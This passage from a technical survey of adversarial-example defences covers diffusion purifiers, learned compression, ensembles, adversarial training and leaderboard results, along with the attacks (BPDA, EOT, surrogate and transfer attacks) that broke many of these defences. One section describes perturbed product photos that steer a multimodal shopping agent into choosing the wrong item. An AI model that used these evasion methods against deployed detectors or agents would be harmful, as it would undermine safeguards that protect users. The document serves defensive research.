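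The protection also weakens if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. A majority vote over many reconstructions would prevent this, but it would also average out the variation the defence relies on.

### Defenders' replies

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the denoiser by training it on adversarial perturbations. Their method, ADDT, searches for a perturbation that still fools a fixed classifier after one-step denoising. It then trains the diffusion model to recover the original picture.

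Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, so ADDT keeps the ranking of the perturbation's entries but replaces their values with Gaussian ones. For example, if the perturbation is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and the random Gaussian values are (0.1, 1.4, −0.6), the largest value replaces the largest entry, and so on down the ranking, to give (1.4, −0.6, 0.1). ADDT mixes the result with ordinary Gaussian noise before training.

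Against an attack of 200 steps with 20 draws each, this raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8%, without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the draws, so the denoiser had become better at removing perturbations. On ImageNet, however, accuracy under the same attack rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data may be necessary, as they are for adversarially trained classifiers.

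They also tried adding more randomness with an extra sampling step that injects noise during denoising. This raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 56.0% to 59.8% but reduced its clean accuracy from 89.3% to 85.3%. Given the results with known draws, an attack that averages over more draws might remove much of this gain.

NADD, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, adds much more noise at the start and then guides the reconstruction towards a point a short random distance from the input. Guiding it towards the input itself could restore the perturbation. With the random offset, the result should fall within a ring around the input. The guidance weakens as the noise decreases and stops before the final steps. The process needs 29 steps on ImageNet and takes 1.08 seconds per picture, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier defence by Lee and Kim that runs the diffusion process eight times. NADD's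 process is also short enough for an attacker to compute exact gradients.

They prove that, with suitable settings, the result is very likely to stay within the ring's outer edge. They prove a much weaker guarantee for the inner edge, which is meant to keep the perturbation from returning. The result lies outside that edge with a probability of at least 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps, or about 0.7% for 29 steps.

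Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD has a robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255, which they describe as a record and an improvement of about two points. They measured this with AutoAttack, which has overestimated the robustness of other randomised purifiers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a diffusion purifier's accuracy on ImageNet differed by nearly 12 points between a shorter and a longer attack, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that NADD is the stronger defence.

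### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared the inputs and outputs of several purifiers to see why the identity-based attack that broke PixelDefend works poorly against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression preserve most of a picture's structure. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the gradient at the output can be a poor guide to how the attacker should change the input.

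They tested the difference by attacking a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. One attack treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and the other, PGDTransfer, used the purifier's true gradients. Both averaged over random draws and had a budget of 4/255. They then passed the altered ImageNet images through other purifiers in front of the same classifier. The table gives the attack success rates, including those of plain PGD on the classifier alone.

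| Target purifier | PGD, purifier ignored | Identity gradients | True gradients of the fast purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

DiffPure stopped about 84% of these attacks when they used identity gradients but about 36% when they used a better gradient, even though the attacker never used DiffPure itself. Testing only with identity gradients would therefore have overstated DiffPure's robustness. SSNI, a diffusion purifier that chooses a noise level for each picture, did much worse than DiffPure.

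These results also suggest that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection if the attacker knows the classifier. But the attacker needs a suitable surrogate. When Wang and colleagues built the attack against a simple blurring defence instead, it fooled DiffPure less than 8% of the time.

They also tested three attacks designed by other researchers for diffusion purifiers, again using the fast purifier as the surrogate. DiffAttack, which adds a loss on the intermediate stages of denoising, succeeded against DiffPure on 60.0% of pictures. DiffBreak reached 53.0% and DiffHammer 47.2%. All three attacks had to transfer to a purifier they had not used, so these results do not show how they would rank in a full white-box setting. DiffBreak also worked under a different limit, based on a measure of perceived similarity.

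### Learned compression

If much of diffusion's robustness comes from random draws, a deterministic method such as learned image compression gives a cleaner test of whether realistic reconstructions help. One network encodes the picture in a compact form and another rebuilds it. Engineers can train the pair only to stay close to the original pixel values, or also to produce results that resemble real photographs. A decoder trained for realism may replace a tree's leaves with different but plausible ones, where an ordinary decoder would leave a blur.

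In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested CRDR, a compression model with adjustable realism, as a preprocessing step for an ImageNet classifier. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 images under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

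Realism also improves accuracy on clean pictures, which explains part of the difference. But after 400 attack steps the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the other, so realism seems to help against the attack as well. Accuracy changed by less than a point between 200 and 400 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably not lower it much further.

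Another compression model, Hyperprior, seemed far stronger. Under the same 400-step attack it kept 78.9% accuracy, almost the same as its clean accuracy, and it kept 77.8% even with a budget of 16/255. Räber and colleagues suspected masked gradients and replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, which made almost no difference to the attack. They then trained a separate network to imitate the compressor and attacked using that network's gradients, which reduced Hyperprior's accuracy at 4/255 to about 1% in only ten steps. The same kind of attack on the realistic CRDR model was less effective than one using its true gradients, which supports the view that CRDR's remaining accuracy is not just due to masking.

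Räber and colleagues describe CRDR's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion purifiers, with a small fraction of the computing time. CRDR processed 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's defence took over an hour. Under ten-step attacks, CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy, DiffPure 38.7% and Lee and Kim's defence 42.2%. These figures do not show which defence is most robust, because CRDR's accuracy roughly halved under longer attacks and the results for the diffusion defences come from Lee and Kim's paper.

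A reconstructed image can look realistic but have the wrong content. Räber and colleagues observed that attacks could change the details the decoder adds while the image still looked natural to a person. When they put CRDR in front of 11 already robust classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of all of them.

### Purifying what an agent sees

An agent built on a multimodal model may have to read a whole web page before it acts, and an attacker may control one photograph on that page. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers in this setting on an agent based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw a shop page with five products and had to choose the one requested. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose that product. Each pixel value could change by up to 64/255, a clearly visible change, but human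 annotators still identified the products as well as they did in unaltered photographs.

Shrinking a page to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model works on destroys small text, even when there is no attack. In a separate task, answering questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture before purification reduced accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced it by 4.0 points, but only when the agent took a majority vote over 20 reconstructions. At 1.4 seconds each, these take about 28 seconds per photograph.

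On the shop pages, Lin and colleagues compared attackers unaware of the defence with an adaptive attacker who optimised the picture through it. The main diffusion defence, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the regions the model responds to most strongly. DC-4 is a fast version with four denoising steps, and DC-4+ adds more noise to the remaining regions. In the table, "clean cost" is the accuracy lost on unaltered pages, in percentage points.

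| Defence | Pages attacked | Clean cost | Accuracy, defence unknown | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 60 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 60 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 60 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

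DC-4 and the fixed noise level did much better than JPEG and plain noise under both attacks, though each lost at least 30 points under the adaptive attack. The two diffusion defences that adjust the noise to the input, SSNI and DiffCAP, did poorly even when the attacker didn't know about them.

The adaptive attack was fairly weak compared with those in the CIFAR-10 tests. It took 60 steps with two random draws per step, or 120 gradients, and Lin and colleagues' 180-step convergence check used only 360. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still falling between 200 and 4,000 gradients. Lin and colleagues therefore call their adaptive figures for diffusion upper bounds. DC-4+ is the hardest result to interpret, because it beat DC-4 by less than two points against unaware attackers but by 23 points against the adaptive one. Its extra noise may destroy more of the perturbation, or it may only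 make the gradient harder to estimate from two draws. The 80.8% for DC-4+ is based on 60 pages and has a 95% interval of 70.8% to 90.0%.

SSNI's failure bears on the premise that adversarial inputs lie off the natural distribution. SSNI estimates how unusual a picture is and adds more noise to the more unusual ones. When Lin and colleagues tested it on perturbations made of smooth, coarse patterns, its estimated noise level rose by only about 1% for the altered photographs, even though the attack was plainly visible. On the same 60 pages, a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images as much as SSNI did kept 75.0% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence, compared with 56.7% for SSNI.

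Purifying only the product photographs reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent's choice depends on those photographs. The attacker has to alter the same pixels that the agent needs to read, so removing the perturbation always risks damaging that information.

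## Changing the model: layers, ensembles and adversarial training

Purification and random transformations alter the picture before the network classifies it. Other defences change the network itself, by adding unusual layers, combining several networks or training on different pictures. These changes can stop an attack by hiding the gradient, which leaves every adversarial example in existence, or by moving the decision boundary further from the pictures, which removes some of them.

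The two-number classifier illustrates both. It computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, which gives the "cat" at (0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.4, and an l-infinity change of 0.08 reaches its boundary. Multiplying the score by 1,000, as before, flattens the cross-entropy loss but leaves the boundary 0.08 away. Changing the rule to 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 keeps the score at 0.4 but moves the boundary to a distance of 0.133, so an attacker who can change each number by at most 0.1 now fails even with a perfect gradient.

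### Three defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, trains two networks in turn. The first learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first one's probabilities, such as 90% "cat" and 8% "fox". During training, both divide their logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

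When trained at T = 100, a network with two classes needs a gap of 400 between its logits to give the correct class a probability of 98%. After training, the designer sets T back to 1, and a gap that large then flattens cross-entropy, just as multiplying the score by 1,000 did. Dividing the logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any answers. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every picture because it uses the logits directly.

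Jacob Buckman and colleagues (2018) proposed thermometer encoding in response to the argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. It writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. The network can learn a separate weight for each digit, so its response to a pixel value can be nonlinear. But with ten levels and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can still push about 31% of evenly spread values over the next threshold in whichever direction helps the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get a usable gradient, and against their attack the encoding gave no protection of its own. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone.

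Stochastic activation pruning, by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues (2018), randomly switches off units inside a trained network. Each unit in a layer has an activation h, the number it passes on. The defence draws r units with replacement, favouring large activations, sets the rest to zero and scales up the survivors:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and a survivor passes on hⱼ / qⱼ.

Here pⱼ is the chance of picking unit j in one draw, and qⱼ is the chance that it survives because it is picked at least once in r draws. For a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r = 4, the units survive with probabilities of 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%. When the smallest unit survives, it passes on 2.9 instead of 1, which keeps its average contribution the same.

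In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported completely defeating six defences, including pruning. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the attack had been run on a faulty copy of the pruning defence. The real defence averages its output over several random passes, but the copy used only one. A single pass is noisier, so the copy matched the published clean accuracy of about 83% only when r was twice the width of the layer. In the example above, doubling r raises the chances of survival to 98%, 94%, 83% and 57%, so the copy pruned much less than the real defence.

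Dhillon and Carlini reset r to the layer's width and averaged over 100 passes. Against this version, the 2018 attack produced the attacker's chosen label less than 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, even after more than 10,000 steps with a budget of about 8/255. The defence kept the accuracy its inventors had claimed.

The pruned network still had masked gradients. Adversarial examples crafted on the same network without pruning reached their target label 70% of the time on the pruned network, so a transfer attack worked better than a white-box one. This suggested a new use of BPDA, in which the attacker runs the network with pruning but computes the gradient as if there were none. The redesigned attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

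The 2018 conclusion was therefore right, although the experiment behind it was invalid. Carlini had written the faulty copy himself. He and Dhillon say that needing a different value of r should have raised suspicion, and that nobody would have found the error if both groups had not published their code.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several networks. This can protect against an attack that fools only one of them, but adversarial examples made for one network often fool the others too. An attacker who knows all the networks can also treat their average as one large network and follow its gradient. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, conclude that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

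Their alternative gives each class a string of bits and trains separate networks to predict the bits. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If any two strings differ in at least five places, an attacker has to flip at least three bits to change the answer. This should help if a change to the input that flips one bit tends not to flip the others. Philippon and Gagné found these ensembles more robust than ordinary ones under adaptive attack, but they too added adversarial training to improve the result.

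Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a more ambitious design that seemed to match the best defences without any adversarial training. It has three parts:

- **Several resolutions.** The network receives four copies of a CIFAR picture at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarged again. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small random changes of contrast and colour.
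- **Votes from inside the network.** A small linear classifier reads each intermediate layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that a picture of a dog altered to fool the final layer still looks like a dog to most earlier layers.
- **A voting rule called CrossMax.** This stops one overconfident member from deciding the result.

An example with three networks shows how CrossMax works. The networks score "dog" and "cat" as (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 12), and the attacker has fooled the last one. Averaging gives 3 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", so the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each network's highest score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each class, which is zero for both here, and takes the median for each class. "Dog" wins by 0 to −1. When the ensemble consists of layers of one network, CrossMax uses the third-highest value instead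 of the median.

The strongest version combined three such networks. Under the randomised version of AutoAttack at 8/255, it kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78.1% and 51.3%, above the 73.7% and 42.7% that were the best published results at the time. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 pictures, so their margin of error is seven or eight points.

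In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found signs of gradient masking before they designed their own attack. In one test, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the pictures.

They traced much of the masking to CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax uses the score of only one ensemble member, and that member may change during the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended this switching to frustrate attackers. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by crafting pictures on a copy of the model that took a plain average of the members' scores, then testing them on the real defence. The table gives accuracy on 100 test pictures for a single network trained with the published code.

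| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

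As with the attack on pruning, an earlier version of this attack had an error. In November 2024, an earlier version of the paper reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its budget. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. After four rounds the change had reached about 31/255, and it could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the finished pictures and checking them with a separate program.

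Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers, under an attack that stays within the budget. Outsiders could not test the versions with the highest claimed accuracy, because neither those models nor their training code is public. The defence may therefore be somewhat more robust than the table suggests, but 20% would still be less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

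The dispute also concerned what counts as evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes that make sense to people, and an attack meant to make their model answer "cat" does produce catlike shapes. Zhang and colleagues accept that robust models often have this property, but their result shows that a model can have it and still be easy to fool.

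Fort also objects to the budget itself. His attack changed a picture of a house so that the model classified it as a road, and a picture of the sea so that the model classified it as a mountain. When he showed both to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong answers. The evidence is thin, because he showed only two pictures and people had to choose from a list, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what a small, blurry picture shows.

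### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the decision boundary directly. The version that Mądry and colleagues established solves

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of pictures, an attack such as PGD looks for the most damaging changes within the budget, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

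The two rules from the start of this section show why this helps. Both give the cat a score of 0.4 and therefore the same loss of 0.51, so ordinary training on this picture does not favour either. Under the worst change of 0.1, the loss is 0.74 for 2x₁ − 3x₂ and 0.64 for 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4. Adversarial training therefore favours the second rule, which relies less on x₂. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, it stops rewarding features that a small change can reverse.

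Because the maximum is hard to find, how well the training works depends on the attack. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. One-step attacks need much less, but a network trained on them may suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which it learns to resist only one-step attacks and remains vulnerable to those with more steps.

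The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack at four budgets. At the smallest budget, robust accuracy was 22.7% for a one-step method with added noise and 23.8% for ten-step training. At the largest, it fell to 0.0% for the one-step method, compared with 4.1% for ten-step training and 3.5% for a regularised one-step method.

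Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. When an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was available for comparison, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gaps to the best ordinary classifier of any design were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points.

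These averages include many old models, and the ordinary networks come from different sources with different training recipes. The matched comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. The accuracy gap has narrowed for the best CIFAR-10 models. The current leader classifies 93.7% of clean pictures correctly, about one percentage point below the ordinary network that the leaderboard uses for comparison. However, the leader is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional generated pictures.

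Protection against one kind of change may not extend to others. The MNIST network that kept only 2.4% accuracy under Square Attack was trained against l-infinity changes, but the attack used an l2 budget. Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on natural changes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions that includes it.

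Larger models and datasets may improve protection against attacks not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on a web-scale collection of images. It claims 71.0% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record. The model also beat the records for l2 and l1 attacks by 14.2 and 12.9 points, though it was not trained against either. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

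### Does the architecture help?

A new architecture often arrives with more data or a better training recipe, so a fair test has to keep those the same. Feature denoising, which Cihang Xie and others proposed in 2018, is an example. It adds blocks to a network that average the features at each position with those at similar positions, which is meant to remove the noise that an attack creates inside the network. Their adversarially trained ImageNet network was far more robust than earlier ones, but most of the gain came from large-scale adversarial training. The denoising blocks added only about three points over the same network trained in the same way without them.

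Smooth activation functions can make a bigger difference. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that these jumps give the attack used in training a poor gradient. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. With a more useful gradient, the training attack finds better adversarial examples for the network to learn from. The smooth curve doesn't hide the gradient from an attacker.

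Once a network has a smooth activation function, refining its shape may add little. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a learned activation function, trained with about six million generated images, at 61.6% robust accuracy. Another network of the same size reached 60.7% with one million, and the extra data could explain the difference.

Making a network wider improves its robustness only slightly. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as a basic network. Doubling its width roughly quadruples the number of weights, but in three papers on the leaderboard that tested both widths with the same method, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 to 0.8 points.

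Larger networks gain more when they have more data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which used 100 million generated pictures, robust accuracy rose from 58.5% for a small ResNet to 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10. Better pictures can help more than this increase in size. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.3% with the WideResNet-28-10 and only 20 million pictures.

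Transformers have no clear advantage over convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture. Yutong Bai and colleagues found in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that convolutional networks can match transformers against adversarial attacks if trained with the transformers' recipes. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best transformer scores 57.6%, well below the best convolutional networks, but the two groups used different data and methods. One of the closest to equal comparisons is between two 70-layer convolutional networks that each used 50 million generated pictures. The redesigned network scores 71.1% and the standard one 70.7%.

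### The current leaders and the predicted limit

In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024. Its accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 was 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The top model on the CIFAR-100 list had 42.66%.

Bunzel reports that the top-ranked ImageNet model at 4/255 in July 2026 was a Swin-L transformer with an extra operation called MeanSparse. Its accuracy was 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on clean pictures. He examined 30 ImageNet models, which did not include the large transformer with a claimed accuracy of 71.0%. None of the models in his study dates from after 2024, so the ranking may lag behind unpublished or unsubmitted work.

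The ranking also covers only some kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues generally require a model to have usable gradients, give the same answer each time and classify a picture without running an optimisation. These rules exclude most random transformations and diffusion purifiers. Adversarial training's dominance of the leaderboard therefore doesn't by itself show that it beats these defences, although the comparisons in earlier sections mostly suggest that it does.

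*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, also estimates how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%, and that gains far beyond the present record would take an impractical amount of computation.

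The researchers also showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered pictures no longer show their original class. This is consistent with Fort's house and sea examples. If the estimate is right, part of the gap between 73.7% and 100% accuracy is due to a flaw in the test. But the human study was small, and the 90% ceiling is extrapolated from today's methods, so a different training method might follow another curve.

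### Adding other defences to adversarial training

Several entries on the leaderboard add a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations of each feature around its average. The inventors expected this to suppress adversarial changes while barely affecting clean images. Another design adds a neural ODE block, which processes features by following a differential equation towards a stable point.

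The table compares each combination with the network it started from. The last column uses the strongest attack known to RobustBench. That attack used BPDA against MeanSparse, and against the ODE network it relied partly on examples transferred from the original network.

| Added component | Dataset | Original network | Combination, AutoAttack | Combination, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
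| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four combinations scored higher than the original under AutoAttack but lower under an attack that took the component into account. By contrast, a newer attack on the original CIFAR-100 network reduced its accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%. The ImageNet leader uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so that figure may also be too high.

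*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its plug-in raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against a combined set of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss on clean pictures. The attacks it lists are standard, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. MeanSparse also showed a gain under AutoAttack, so this result can't count as an improvement until the plug-in has been tested against an attack designed for it.

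Combining a robust network with an ordinary one has the more modest aim of recovering clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of the two and gives the robust network more weight when that network's confidence is high. On CIFAR-100, it has 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, where there was less clean accuracy to recover, it has 95.2% and 69.7%, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for a robust network of the same design as the one it uses.

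## Protection against weaker attackers and in deployed systems

Most of the defences described so far, apart from randomised smoothing and adversarial training, fail once an attacker has the weights and takes the defence into account. Few real attackers have that much information, so a defence that fails this test might still stop many of them.

### Is partial protection worth having?

One argument for partial protection is that real attackers are limited in what they know and can do. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) places most of them somewhere between full knowledge of the model and none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders face similar limits with network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic. They can't see a deployed detector's gradients, the detector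 isn't built to answer their queries, and they can't change one feature of their traffic without affecting others. Their most practical attack is therefore to make simple changes blindly and hope that the detector misses the result.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue on economic grounds that the purpose of a defence is to make attacks more expensive, since an attacker with enough resources will always succeed. A defence that works only against poorly informed attackers is therefore still useful, because such attackers are more common.

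Attackers may know more than the defender assumes. Google Chrome's phishing detector runs in the browser, so every user has a copy. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers cracked Google's page filter in 2016. Google has since added an image classifier, and *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* reports that specially made phishing pages bypassed it completely while still looking convincing.

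An attacker can also copy a defence without seeing inside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who trained an imitation of the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. An attacker may not even need a copy, since Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that a search without gradients is often enough to break a defence.

People may also rely on protection they don't have. A company that believes its filter is robust may stop checking the filter's decisions by hand. A limited claim is useful only if the defender states it in advance, but the limits of a defence may become clear only after someone has broken it. When *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre, Sabre's designers replied that attacks that don't use gradients were out of scope. They also said that an adaptive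 evaluation meant running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the worst result. The paper objects that they had never said their defence was meant to resist only those attacks, and that hundreds of published defences already meet such a standard.

### Nine defences against attackers without the weights

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences against attackers who did not have the weights. In their main test, the attacker had 1% to 100% of the training pictures (500 to 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and could ask the defended system for labels. As in the attack by Papernot and colleagues described earlier, the attacker trained a surrogate on the system's labels for these and extra generated pictures, then used the surrogate to craft adversarial examples.

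Mahmood and colleagues call this attack adaptive because the surrogate is trained on the defended system's outputs and so imitates both the defence and the classifier. The adaptive attacks described earlier differ in that a person designs each one for a particular defence.

They measured how much each defence raised accuracy over an undefended network under the same attack. If the undefended network gets 20% of the altered pictures right and the defended one gets 35%, the gain is 15 percentage points. They tested the defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They considered a gain of less than 25 points marginal, and seven of the nine defences gained less than that on each dataset, although the seven differed between datasets.

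The table gives the gains in percentage points, mostly under an untargeted momentum attack. "Full data" means the attacker had the whole training set, and the averages cover all the amounts of data tested.

| Defence | How it works | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz | several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation, reject a picture unless all agree | 66.7 with full data | 80.9 with full data |
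| The Odds are Odd | adds noise and rejects a picture if its scores react unusually | 31.9 with full data, 19.3 on average | 2.3 on average |
| BaRT | applies many random transformations | at least 12 with full data, otherwise none or a loss | over 25 for at least one attack |
| Feature distillation | uses a modified form of JPEG compression | 13.8 with full data, otherwise none or a loss | a loss |
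| ComDefend | compresses and rebuilds the picture with neural networks | about none | 8.8 on average |
| Error-correcting codes | gives each class a string of bits | a loss, except when the attacker has 1% of the data | 6.8 on average |
| Distribution classifier | resizes the picture at random many times and classifies the spread of outputs | little or none | little or none |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | a slight loss | about none |
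| k-winners-take-all | passes on only the largest values in each layer | none or a slight loss | none or a slight loss |

The last row shows that gradient masking does nothing to stop a weaker attacker who has a surrogate but has never seen the model's weights. The k-winners-take-all network gives misleading gradients, which hinder a careless white-box attacker, but an attacker with a surrogate never uses those gradients.

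The Odds are Odd gives some support to the case for partial protection. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's detection rate to zero when they had full knowledge of it, but it gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 against attackers who had only its answers. The gain almost disappeared on pictures of clothing, so a defender could not assume it would carry over to a new task.

This defence and BUZz can both reject a picture instead of classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this leaves the attacker with less data for training a surrogate, because a rejected picture gets no class label. But they did not test attacks that search by querying the target directly, partly because label-only query attacks may do badly against randomised defences. That reason does not apply to BUZz, whose transformations are secret but fixed. An attacker could treat each rejection as a failed query and keep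 searching, so the large gains for BUZz may not extend to query attacks.

The version of BUZz that gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 17.1 points. If every error is equally harmful, that defence is worthwhile only when more than about 20% of incoming pictures are adversarial. If an error on an adversarial picture does ten times as much harm as one on a clean picture, the threshold falls to about 2.5%.

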